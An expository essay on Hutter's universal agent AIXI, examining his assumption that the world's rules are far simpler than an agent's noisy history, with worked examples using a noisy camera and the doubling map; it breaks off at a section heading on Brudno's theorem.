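# The complexity of an agent's history and the assumption that the world's rules are compressible

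## Histories, rules and the assumption Hutter made about them

A universal agent is an idealised learner that, given unlimited computing power, could cope with any world whose behaviour a computer program can describe. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the theory of such agents in 2000. He combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which shorter programs count as more plausible explanations of data, with sequential decision theory, which works out the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities of what will follow. Hutter called the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run it, and researchers use it mainly as an ideal against which to compare practical methods.

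In one short passage, Hutter also described the kind of world he had in mind for such an agent. He made three claims about complexity, which may not hold in every world. Because of noise, the complexity of the agent's input record grows in proportion to its length. The rules behind the record are far shorter than the record. The rules may also grow without bound if new aspects of the world keep appearing.

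### Agent and environment

In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent produces an action y_k, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment then returns an input x_k, and cycle k+1 begins. Each input consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. The agent's history is the sequence of all actions and inputs up to cycle k.

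The environment, written μ, is a probability distribution over the next input, given the history and the latest action. A deterministic world is the special case in which all these probabilities are 0 or 1. Hutter leaves open whether the probabilities stand for real randomness or for ignorance about a deterministic world. His only restriction is that an input may depend on past and current actions but not on future ones. Even the distant past can matter. For example, a door code that the agent saw in cycle 3 may determine what happens in cycle 3,000,000.

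### Kolmogorov complexity

To compare a history with its rules one needs a measure of complexity that applies to both. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a fixed universal computer U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A universal computer can imitate every other computer. Its programs here are self-delimiting, meaning no program is the beginning of another, so U can tell where a program ends without a marker. This makes programs a few bits longer, but it ensures that the numbers 2^(−length) for all programs add up to at most one, so they can later serve as weights.

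Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives "the string of one million ones" as a simple string. A program for it consists of a loop and the number 1,000,000. A self-delimiting description of a whole number n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, which is 29 bits for a million. With the loop, the program might be a hundred bits long on a reasonable machine.

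If you flip a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the record will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records. Fewer than 2^(1,000,000−c) programs are more than c bits shorter than a record, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one record in 2^c can be compressed by more than c bits. For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states the general result that, among strings of any length n, at least a fraction 1 − 1/2^c cannot be compressed by more than c bits.

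The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer is also given y. Extra information cannot raise the complexity by more than a constant, since a program can ignore it, but it can lower the complexity enormously. For example, the coin record has almost no complexity given a copy of itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with different ways of sending someone the text of *Hamlet*. The sender can transmit the full text, a compressed file if the reader has the software to unpack it, or a one-line download command if the reader has an Internet connection. If the reader has memorised the play, the sender need only write "Text of Hamlet".

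All these lengths depend on the computer U. Any universal computer can run a translator for the programs of any other, so switching computers changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of the translator, which does not depend on x. This result is called the invariance theorem. It does not limit how large the constant can be, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can outweigh the complexity of short strings. The choice of computer can also matter greatly for long strings if someone makes it after seeing the data. A machine with one particular coin record built in could print all million bits from a one-bit program. Statements about complexity therefore make sense only if nobody has tailored the computer to the data.

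A worse defect of K is that no program can compute it. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That search program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. One can still approach K from above by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. This estimate can only fall, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached the true value, because a shorter program may still be running. In practice people use compression software, which gives only an upper limit on K.

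### Computable environments and the universal mixture

The theory of universal agents considers only environments that a program can calculate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, defines such environments for sequences of bits without actions. A probability measure μ assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence starts with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations add up to its own, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For example, a fair coin gives every string of length t the probability 2^(−t). The measure is computable if one finite program calculates these numbers to any accuracy. For an agent, the definition is the same except that the probabilities are conditional on its actions. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, extends K from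 strings to distributions by defining the rule complexity K(μ) as the length of the shortest program that calculates μ.

Requiring the world's rules to be computable excludes very little, since a program can contain any finite table of arbitrary entries, however large. But the requirement is still an assumption about nature. Sterkenburg argues that a method that succeeds in all computable worlds deserves the name "universal" only if the sequences we meet always have a computable source, and that is hard to judge.

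An agent does not know which environment it is in. Solomonoff's answer was to average over all of them. With actions included, the universal mixture ξ is

ξ(x_1...x_k | y_1...y_k) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x_1...x_k | y_1...y_k)

where ν runs over the computable environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the mixture in the same way for any countable class of environments and any positive weights; the choice of 2^(−K(ν)) is what gives short programs their advantage. One can reach practically the same mixture by feeding coin flips to a universal computer in place of a program. A given program of length n then comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs account for most of what the machine prints.

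Predictions come from ξ by the ordinary rules of conditional probability. Each new input multiplies an environment's weight in the mixture by the probability that environment gave the input, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose one environment's shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's, so that its starting weight is 2^100 times smaller. If it predicts every bit correctly and with certainty while the other gives even odds, the two weights are equal after 100 bits, because each bit of surprise lowers an environment's weight by the same factor as an extra bit of program length.

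The sum that defines ξ has to include some defective environments, because no program can list only the well-behaved ones. A defective environment's probabilities add up to less than one because its program may stop producing output. ξ is also uncomputable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable method can learn all computable sequences.

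AIXI replaces the unknown μ with ξ and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists its core assumptions as a computable environment, Solomonoff's prior weights, and a specified time horizon or way of discounting future reward. The list does not include the assumption that the true environment has a short program. The weights favor short programs, which helps ξ learn quickly only if μ has one, because the known limit on the prediction errors of ξ grows with K(μ). The choice of computer U also matters more for agents than for predictors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that no invariance theorem is known for AIXI and describe choices of U that make it misbehave drastically.

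### "Constants and Limits"

The passage with the three statements is section 2.8 of Hutter's January 2003 paper, later published as Hutter (2007). An earlier version appears under the same section name in his technical report of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter 2000). In both versions, Hutter asks the reader to imagine an agent at least as intelligent and complex as a human being. Its inputs come from a digital video camera, its actions are images on a monitor, and its rewards may be as simple as a single bit. He then gives illustrative sizes for this agent, which are the same in both versions.

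| Quantity | Hutter's size | In ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bits exchanged per cycle | 2^16 | 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes |
| Cycles so far (k) | 2^24 | about 17 million |
| Cycles in a lifetime (m) | 2^32 | about 4.3 billion |
| Possible input-action pairs | 2^65536 | a number with 19,729 digits |

At 25 cycles a second, roughly the rate of film, this agent has been running for about eight days of a lifetime of about five and a half years. Its history so far is 2^16 bits per cycle × 2^24 cycles = 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes. Each cycle's 2^16 bits include the action as well as the input, so the inputs alone are somewhat shorter. Hutter expects nothing useful from the agent until the number of cycles exceeds the number of bits in a cycle, which takes about 44 minutes here.

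The first statement concerns the complexity of the inputs, K(x_1...x_k). The agent may be dealing with an imperfect human, or with a world that quantum mechanics or chaos makes unpredictable. Either way its inputs contain noise, and Hutter concludes that their complexity grows in proportion to the length of the history. The proportion can be small. If only one bit in a thousand were noise, the complexity would still grow linearly and would reach about 137 megabytes after 2^40 bits. Hutter adds in a footnote that whether truly random processes exist is a difficult question, though quantum indeterminacy comes very close.

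The complexity of the distribution behind the first k inputs, K(μ_k), "is something different", Hutter writes. "We assume that this noisy world operates according to some simple computable rules", he adds, and he expresses this compressibility assumption as K(μ_k) ≪ 2^40 for the sizes above. He does not say how much smaller K(μ_k) must be. A one-gigabyte rulebook, though far longer than any statement of the laws of physics, would arguably qualify because it is less than a hundredth the length of the agent's history. But it would not qualify after the first thousand cycles, about 40 seconds in, when the agent has received only some 8 megabytes and the rules are over a hundred times longer than the data. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on both the world and how long the agent has been running. The assumption is also much stronger than computability, which requires only that the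 rules have some finite length.

The third statement changed between the two versions. In 2000 Hutter called the rules simple and computable, "though not finite", and wrote that new aspects of the environment "may appear" as k grows, causing an unbounded K(μ_k). In 2003 he dropped "though not finite" and wrote that "we may allow" the new aspects. He seems to have replaced a claim about our world with an option for the theorist. The change may also reflect a difficulty, since a single program that governs the world forever has a fixed length, and explaining how the rules could then grow without bound takes some care.

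The proofs do not rely on these limits. Hutter says he states explicitly whenever he uses them, and some of his simpler examples violate them, with inputs of a single bit. He wants theorems that remain meaningful at sizes like those in the table. A guarantee that took effect only after the agent had seen every possible input would be true but useless, because 2^32 cycles are far too few to cover 2^65536 possible inputs. Under the compressibility assumption, K(μ) is small compared with the data, so a guarantee that depends on K(μ) is useful.

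### Why no situation recurs

In Hutter's framework, the state of the world for the agent is its complete history. This history grows with every step, so no state occurs twice ("Every moment in the universe is unique!", as Hutter wrote in 2000).

That is true by definition. Given the sizes in the table, single inputs will hardly ever recur either. Some images are far more likely than others, but a little noise is enough to prevent exact repetition, even when the camera is in a dark room. Suppose that each frame contains just 100 bits that behave like independent coin flips. A lifetime of 2^32 frames contains about 2^63 pairs, and any given pair matches with a probability of at most 2^(−100). The chance of any exact repetition in the agent's life is then below 2^(−37), or less than one in a hundred billion.

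An agent that stored every situation together with what followed it, and looked for a match before acting, would therefore never find one. Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, avoids this problem by treating similar situations as the same. Hutter objects that no obvious measure of similarity would work for all worlds. The universal mixture doesn't need one, because what it carries over from one cycle to the next is how much weight to give each candidate set of rules. Each candidate is a program that makes predictions about every cycle, so if it predicts an image in cycle 5 poorly, it also has less influence on predictions for cycle five million.

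An observer has to start with some preference among rules, though, because data alone cannot supply one. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a puzzle. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. An observer learns that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must guess where it sends 0. Most people would guess that it leaves every number alone and say 0. But 19^16 functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them is the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with remainders taken on division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. The past success of simple guesses doesn't help, because a series of past puzzles is itself a sequence to extrapolate, and the same count applies to it.

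In an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter defended the preference for short rules in two ways. One can accept simplicity as a principle of science that happens to work, or one can assume that simple rules govern the world, in which case looking for simple rules is the way to find them. The second defense is the compressibility assumption. His 2026 paper with Ebtekar and Sutherland is more cautious about simplicity, because a suitable choice of description language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity. It measures the length of a program given all the information the learner already has, as with the reader who knows *Hamlet* by heart. On this approach, the compressibility assumption would concern conditional complexity and would be weaker, because the rules could be long provided that the part the learner does not yet have is short.

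### One record, two sets of rules

An agent's history can be far more complex than the rules that produced it. Suppose an agent receives one bit per cycle from a fair coin for a million cycles. The complexity of its history is almost certainly about a million bits. The rule is that the next bit is 1 with probability one half, whatever came before, and a program for that might take a hundred bits. Another million flips would produce a different history under the same rule.

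An inequality in Hutter's 2003 paper connects the two quantities. For any computable distribution P,

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P) + constant

The first term on the right is the surprise that remains for someone who knows the rules, and the second is the length of the rules. For the coin, the terms are 1,000,000 and about 100. Suppose a second agent receives the same million bits from a tape of the record. Its environment is deterministic, so the first term is zero, but the rules have to contain the whole record, so the second term is about a million. The history complexity is the same, but the rule complexity is about ten thousand times larger. The compressibility assumption therefore holds for the agent with the coin but not for the agent with the tape, even though neither could tell from its inputs which one it was.

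## A simple world seen through a noisy camera

Suppose a short program draws a moving picture, one frame per cycle, and the agent watches it through a noisy camera. The camera flips each bit of every frame independently with a probability of 1%. The flips might come from quantum events in the sensor or from a chaotic process, but only their statistics matter here. The agent's actions don't affect the picture.

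Suppose the program for both the picture and the noise is a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, which is enough to hold an early video game. Suppose also that the history is 2^40 bits long, as in Hutter's illustration, and, for simplicity, that all of those bits are inputs. After one minute the agent has already received about a hundred times as many bits as the program contains, so the compressibility assumption holds from early on.

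### How complex the history becomes

A flip is a surprise of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and a bit that arrives intact is a surprise of only log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits. Weighted by how often each occurs, they give the entropy rate:

H(0.01) = 0.01 · 6.64 + 0.99 · 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits per bit received

Over 2^40 bits this comes to about 8.9 × 10^10 bits of noise, or 11 gigabytes in a history of 137.

By the inequality K(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ) + constant, this figure plus about 50 bits for stating the history's length is an upper limit on the history's complexity. A program that comes close to the limit contains the rules for the picture and a list of flips. It draws the clean picture and then flips the listed bits. Writing out each flip's position in full would take 40 bits, but the gaps between flips average only 100 bits, and an efficient code can record a gap in about 8.1 bits. The list of 1.1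 × 10^10 flips again takes 8.9 × 10^10 bits. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes another code of almost the same length for the tosses of a biased coin. It gives the number of heads and then the record's place in an alphabetical list of all records with that many heads.

A history is unlikely to have a program much shorter than its surprise, −log₂ μ(x). Suppose the shortest program for a history x, whose length is K(x), is more than c bits shorter than the surprise. Then μ(x) < 2^(−c) · 2^(−K(x)). The numbers 2^(−K(x)) for all histories of this length add up to at most one, so the histories with such short programs have a combined probability below 2^(−c), the same limit as for the record of a fair coin.

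The surprise varies between histories because some contain more flips than others. The standard deviation of the number of flips is about 104,000, and each extra flip adds 6.6 bits, so a typical history lies within about 700,000 bits of the average. The million bits of rules are hardly more than this random variation, so even someone who knew the exact complexity of a history could not infer the complexity of the rules from it.

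The counting argument deals with one length at a time. For a history that continues forever, the Levin–Schnorr theorem covers all lengths at once. It uses a definition of randomness by the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is random with respect to μ if it passes every test that a program can carry out for properties that have probability zero under μ. One such test looks for sequences in which the share of flips does not settle at 1%. *Randomness for computable measures and initial segment complexity*, a 2015 paper of that title, gives the theorem for every computable μ. A sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n,

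K(x_1...x_n) ≥ −log₂ μ(x_1...x_n) − c

*Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (Milovanov, 2020) gives a version with a closely related measure of complexity, in which the gap between surprise and complexity either stays below some limit forever or eventually exceeds every limit. Since there are only countably many tests, the camera's output passes all of them with probability one. Its complexity therefore keeps growing by about 0.081 bits for every bit received.

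The growth is linear because the camera flips bits at a constant rate. If the camera improved over time, so that the t-th bit had a 1/t chance of being wrong, errors would never stop, but describing the noise in the first 2^40 bits would take only about 600 bits on average.

### What it costs to learn the rules

Solomonoff's convergence result limits the cumulative prediction error of the universal mixture ξ, which is the expected squared difference between its probabilities and the true ones, summed over time. The derivation is simplest for a perfect camera. The inputs then form a single computable sequence, and the true probability of each next bit is 1. Hutter gets the limit in one line:

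Σ_t (1 − ξ(x_t | x_1...x_{t−1}))² ≤ −½ Σ_t ln ξ(x_t | x_1...x_{t−1}) = −½ ln ξ(x_1x_2...) ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(x_1x_2...)

The first step holds because (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a for a between 0 and 1. The second holds because the probabilities of the successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their logarithms add. The last holds because the sequence's shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K) to the probability ξ gives the sequence, so that probability is at least 2^(−K). If K is a million, the total squared error is at most 346,574. Since this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink toward zero.

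The number of mistakes is also limited. If a predictor always bets on the bit it considers more likely, then each time it loses, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far at least halves. That probability can never fall below 2^(−1,000,000), so there can be at most a million mistakes. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that this kind of limit is the best possible in general. If every string of k bits is a possible beginning, then for any fixed way of betting there is a string on which all k bets lose.

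With the noisy camera the derivation fails, because every flip is a surprise and the total surprise grows forever. The remedy is to compare ξ with an observer who knows the rules and sees the same noise. The true environment μ is one of the terms in the sum that defines ξ, so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x) for every history x. Taking logarithms gives

(−ln ξ(x)) − (−ln μ(x)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The 8.9 × 10^10 bits of noise appear in both terms on the left, so they cancel. The difference is the extra surprise from not knowing the rules, which is at most K(μ) bits regardless of how long the history is or where the flips occur.

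Two more steps lead from here to the prediction error. Milovanov outlines them and points out that the inequality between ξ and μ is the only property of ξ that the proof needs. The average extra surprise over all histories is the sum of the average extra surprises at the individual bits. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the expected extra surprise at one bit is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities that this bit is 0. Therefore

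Σ_t E[(ξ(0 | x_1...x_{t−1}) − μ(0 | x_1...x_{t−1}))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

where E is the average over the histories that μ produces. For the camera the limit is again 346,574. It would be practically the same if the camera flipped 30% of the bits, since a different flip rate changes the program by only a few bits. The universal mixture has to learn the picture and the rate of the noise, and it need not learn the individual flips, which nobody can predict.

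The total also limits how often ξ can be far off. If the summed squared error is at most c, the expected number of times that the two probabilities differ by more than ε is at most c/ε². For ε = 0.1 that is about 35 million bits, the equivalent of 529 frames out of 17 million. These errors need not come at the start, and *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes that in general one cannot determine when they will occur. If a new scene first appears in the fifth year, the agent will make some of its errors then.

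Convergence also fails on some sequences, though a random source produces them with probability zero. Milovanov presents an example by Hutter and Andrei Muchnik. The sequence passes all of Martin-Löf's tests for a fair coin, but it is the binary expansion of a number that a program can approximate from below. One defective environment can therefore predict every zero in the sequence with certainty. If a universal mixture gives this environment enough weight, the mixture's predictions never converge to one half.

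No computer can run ξ, and a good approximation to it may lose the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose total surprise, averaged over histories drawn from the mixture, exceeds the ideal by at most η bits. In a particular environment, its squared error can still be of the order of η · 2^K(μ). To show this, they take an opening stretch of history that is certain in one environment but has a tiny probability q under the mixture, and replace the next η/q predictions with even odds. The average hardly changes, because that opening is rare under the mixture. But an agent in that environment gets all of the bad predictions. If the environment's rules take a million bits to describe, the errors could continue for longer than any lifetime. Averaged over environments according to their prior weights, the extra error is only of order η. Li and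 Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models, which learn by predicting text, can do well on benchmarks overall and poorly in rare situations.

### From probabilities to decisions

An agent uses its predictions to make decisions, and a small error in a probability can change a decision. Hutter's loss bound covers any choice whose loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the choice and the next input. In Hutter's example, someone chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while the sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in eight.

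Let L_μ be the expected total loss of someone who knows the true probabilities and L_ξ that of someone who relies on the universal mixture. Hutter's bound is

L_ξ − L_μ ≤ 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ))

Suppose each decision in the camera example is a bet on the next bit, with a loss of 1 for a wrong bet. An observer who knows the rules always bets on the clean picture and loses whenever a bit flips, which happens about 1.1 × 10^10 times. With K(μ) = 10^6, the first term on the right is 1.4 million and the second is about 175 million. The universal predictor therefore makes at most about 1.8 × 10^8 additional errors, which is 1.6% of the unavoidable number and raises the error rate from 1% to at most about 1.016%. In a history a hundred times as long, the additional errors would be at most about 0.16% of the unavoidable ones, because the unavoidable errors grow in proportion to the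 length, while the bound on additional errors grows only with its square root.

The square root contains L_μ because the bound has to cover decisions that are almost a toss-up, not because noise makes learning harder. If a bit is 1 with a probability of 50.1%, an error of 0.001 in the predicted probability is enough to reverse the bet. The limit on the squared error allows about 3.5 × 10^11 errors of that size. Each reversed bet adds only 0.002 wrong predictions on average, but together they could add almost 700 million.

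With 1% noise, each bit has a 99% chance of matching the clean picture. The universal predictor bets against the clean picture only if it gives the matching bit a probability of one half or less, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.49. On average, this can happen at most 346,574/0.49² times, or about 1.4 million. The excess is therefore at most about 1.4 million errors, which is less than a hundredth of the figure from the general bound and doesn't grow with the number of flips.

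The loss bound assumes that the agent's decisions do not influence its inputs, which is true of this camera. If they do, the probabilities of ξ still converge for the actions the agent actually takes, but Hutter notes that no comparable bound on losses can hold for active agents in general.

### Structure and noise in a single record

In this example the division into rules and noise was given from the start, but an observer has only the unlabeled record. In the 1970s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to find the division from the record itself. His method describes a record x in two parts. The first specifies a finite set A that contains x, and the second gives x's position in a list of A's members. The set serves as a model because it captures what x has in common with the other members. The whole description takes K(A) + log₂|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members,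 and apart from small terms this can't be less than K(x).

For the record from the camera, three sets are instructive:

| Set A | Bits to specify A | Bits to find x in A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records of 2^40 bits | under 200 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| All records with as many flips as x | about 10^6 | 8.9 × 10^10 | 8.9 × 10^10 |
| x alone | 8.9 × 10^10 | 0 | 8.9 × 10^10 |

The set of all records leaves out the picture, and its total is about twelve times too long. The set containing only x gives the shortest possible total, but it includes every flip in the model. The set of records with the right number of flips gives an equally short total and is a far simpler model.

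A set whose total comes close to K(x) is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, a 2020 paper, explains that the simplest such set is a minimal sufficient statistic and that its complexity is called the sophistication of x. The camera's record has a complexity of 89 billion bits but a sophistication of at most about a million bits. Semenov and colleagues quote a 1988 paper by Koppel, who introduced sophistication as "the minimal amount of planning" behind a string. A row of zeros needs almost no planning, and neither does a record of coin flips. They also quote a survey's claim that the best set for the Mona Lisa would describe the painting "up to brush strokes".

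Kolmogorov's structure function gives, for each number of bits k allowed for the model, the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a complexity of at most k. For the camera's record, it starts at about 1.1 × 10^12 and has fallen to 8.9 × 10^10 by the time k reaches about a million. By then the model has captured all the structure, and each further bit can only fix one more bit of noise, so the function falls by one for every increase of one in k. Kolmogorov regarded this steady decline, beginning at a small k, as the mark of a record that is random in a positive sense, whereas a high complexity alone shows only that the record has no short description.

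Sophistication can be much lower than rule complexity. Suppose the million bits of rules consist almost entirely of fifteen patternless frames, which the program shows in an endless loop. An agent has to learn these frames to predict well, so K(μ) is about a million bits. But the record x also belongs to the set of all noisy loops of any fifteen frames. Specifying that set takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and picking out x from it takes 8.9 × 10^10 bits for the flips and a million for the frames. The total is as short as before, but the model is much simpler. Sophistication therefore leaves out the frames, although for prediction they belong to the rules.

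Because K is uncomputable, nobody can prove that the data a model leaves unexplained is noise. Semenov and colleagues point out that one can still refute such a model by finding a short description of the supposed noise. For example, if the camera's flips came from a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed, the history complexity would be about a million bits instead of 89 billion, and anyone who discovered the seed would have to abandon the noise model.

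A model can also leave only noise unexplained and still be bad, because it can contain useless information. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) measures how far x is from a typical outcome of a distribution P by its randomness deficiency, −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P). If P is uniform over a set A, the first term is log₂|A|. In one example, x is a random n-bit string, and A contains every n-bit string except y, another random string unrelated to x. The deficiency of x is still close to zero, but the specification of A has to include y, which makes it n bits longer than the specification of the full set. The paper proves that a model with such useless content always has a simpler replacement that fits about as well.

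One could predict from the best model alone instead of averaging over all of them. Milovanov proposes a predictor that always uses the distribution Q with the smallest value of 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x). The factor of 3 gives simple distributions an extra advantage. These predictions converge on every sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense, including those on which a universal mixture can fail. But his upper bound on the total squared error is of order K(μ) · 2^(1.5 K(μ)). For the camera, this bound has more than 450,000 digits, while the bound for the mixture is 346,574. Milovanov leaves open whether the actual error is anywhere near that high.

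Some strings have no simple model that leaves only noise. Kolmogorov called a string (α, β)-stochastic if some distribution of complexity at most α gives it a randomness deficiency of at most β. The camera's record meets this condition with α at about a million and β at 20, except with a probability of less than one in a million. Shen proved that for some strings both numbers have to be large.

To construct such a string of length n, consider all sets with complexity at most n/4 and at most 2^(n/2) members. There are fewer than 2^(n/4+1) of these sets, so they contain fewer than 2^(3n/4+1) strings in total and miss most of the 2^n strings of length n. Let u be the alphabetically first string they miss. Finding u requires only n and the program of at most n/4 bits that runs longest before it stops. Once it stops, all the other programs of that size that ever stop have stopped too, so one can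 check every set they printed. The complexity of u is therefore about n/4. But every set of complexity at most n/4 that contains u has more than 2^(n/2) members, and a typical member of such a set has complexity of about n/2 or more. So u is highly atypical in every model simpler than about n/4 bits, which is roughly the length of u's own shortest program.

An agent is very unlikely to receive such a string from a camera. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, the probability that a program using random numbers produces an n-bit string that is not (α, α)-stochastic is at most 2^(−α), up to a factor that grows only as a power of n. They credit Leonid Levin with the explanation that non-stochastic strings contain a lot of information about which programs eventually stop, and a random process is unlikely to produce that much information about any fixed sequence. They consider it a philosophical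 question whether such strings occur in the real world.

### Could a deterministic program store the noise?

Someone who believes the world is deterministic may object to probabilistic rules. The camera's world could be a machine that stores both the picture and the flips, like the tape that replaced the coin. Its rules would then be about 8.9 × 10^10 bits long, and the guarantees that depend on K(μ) would seem much weaker.

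But a mixture of deterministic programs makes practically the same predictions as a mixture of probabilistic environments. Solomonoff's original predictor, the universal computer fed with coin flips, uses only deterministic programs and gives a history x the probability

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−length(p))

where p runs over the programs whose output starts with x, without counting superfluous bits at the end of a program.

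One string of a million bits draws the picture and makes the computer read the rest of the program as a coded list of flips. With an efficient code, the share of continuations that lead to a particular list equals the probability of that list. All the programs that begin with this string therefore contribute a total of about 2^(−1,000,000) · μ(x) to M(x), the same amount that the single noisy environment μ contributes to ξ(x). Among those that agree with the history so far, 99% by weight continue with an intact bit and 1% with a flip, so together these deterministic programs give an intact bit a probability of 99%.

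Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, illustrate this with two doors, one with a cat behind it and the other with a dog. Someone who is 60% sure that the cat is behind the first door is averaging over two deterministic worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter compare noisy environments to the points inside a triangle, each of which is a weighted average of the three corners. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two kinds of predictor form exactly the same class. Every M is a universal mixture with suitable weights, and every universal mixture is the M of a suitable universal computer. For one fixed computer, M and ξ may still differ by a constant factor. Even a factor of 2^100 would add only 100 bits to K(μ), which raises the limit on the total squared error by about 35.

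A program might also store all past flips and then predict that the noise is over. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the prior weights automatically penalize a hypothesis that merely copies complex data into its program. For the camera, storing the flips takes 8.9 × 10^10 bits, as much as the noisy environment loses in surprise. The program also has to state when the noise ends, which takes up to about 50 more bits and makes its weight up to 2^50 times smaller than that of the noisy environment. The next flip, which arrives after 100 bits on average, eliminates it.

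The guarantees also hold if a deterministic mechanism produces every flip. In that case, the mistake bound for noiseless sequences allows at most one mistake per bit of program, or 8.9 × 10^10. This bound is correct but weak, since the same predictor makes only about 1.1 × 10^10 mistakes on a typical record of this kind. The limit on extra surprise holds for every individual history and every computable μ, so we can use whichever description gives the better result. A short probabilistic description is enough if it fits the record well, even when the mechanism is deterministic.

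## A chaotic system started from a simple or a typical state

Hutter named quantum mechanics and chaos as sources of noise in an agent's inputs. But a chaotic system can be fully deterministic. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) cites chaos as something that looks complex but can have a simple description, such as one formula applied repeatedly. Both remarks can be right, because the complexity of a chaotic history depends on the system's starting state.

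### The doubling map

The doubling map is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its state is a number x from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part (2x modulo 1). Starting from 0.3, the state moves to 0.6, then to 0.2 (from 1.2), 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose an agent receives one bit per cycle, 0 if x is below one half and 1 otherwise, and the agent's actions have no effect.

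In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point, so the state 0.b₁b₂b₃... becomes 0.b₂b₃b₄.... The agent sees the first digit at each step, so its inputs are the binary digits of the starting state, in order. The system is chaotic because errors in the state also double at each step. Someone who knows only the first 33 digits of the starting state can predict the agent's first 33 inputs and nothing after them.

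If the system starts from the fractional part of π, 0.14159..., the agent receives 0010010000111111 and so on. The record looks irregular, but a program that calculates π can print it. Such a program might take a thousand bits, plus about 51 bits to state a length of 2^40. If the history became a thousand times longer, its complexity would rise by only about 11 bits, because it grows roughly as the logarithm of the length.

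From a typical start, by contrast, the history almost certainly gains one incompressible bit per step, because choosing x at random from the interval amounts to choosing each binary digit by a coin flip. Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2008), in *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy*, call a state computable if a program can approximate it to any accuracy. Programs are countable, so computable states are too, and a random choice hits one with probability zero. Yet every interval contains infinitely many of them, so an agent that measures the start with finite precision can't determine which kind of history to expect.

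The complexity can also grow at intermediate rates. If every second digit of the starting state is 0 and the others come from coin flips, it grows by half a bit per step. If each digit is 1 with a probability of 1%, the doubling map produces the noisy camera's pattern of flips, and the complexity grows by 0.081 bits per step.

The formula is the same in all these cases, but the agent's environment μ differs because it includes the probabilities of the possible starts. With a uniformly random start, μ is exactly the environment of a fair coin, and its rule complexity is perhaps a hundred bits. The universal mixture soon predicts even odds and can't do better. With the start at π, μ is deterministic and its rule complexity is about a thousand bits. After the program for π has predicted about 900 bits correctly, its weight in the mixture matches the coin's. By the mistake bound for noiseless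 sequences, the mixture makes at most about a thousand wrong predictions, however long the history is.

The compressibility assumption therefore holds for both starting states, but Hutter's claim that a history's complexity grows in proportion to its length holds only for the typical one.

### Entropy and Brudno's theorem

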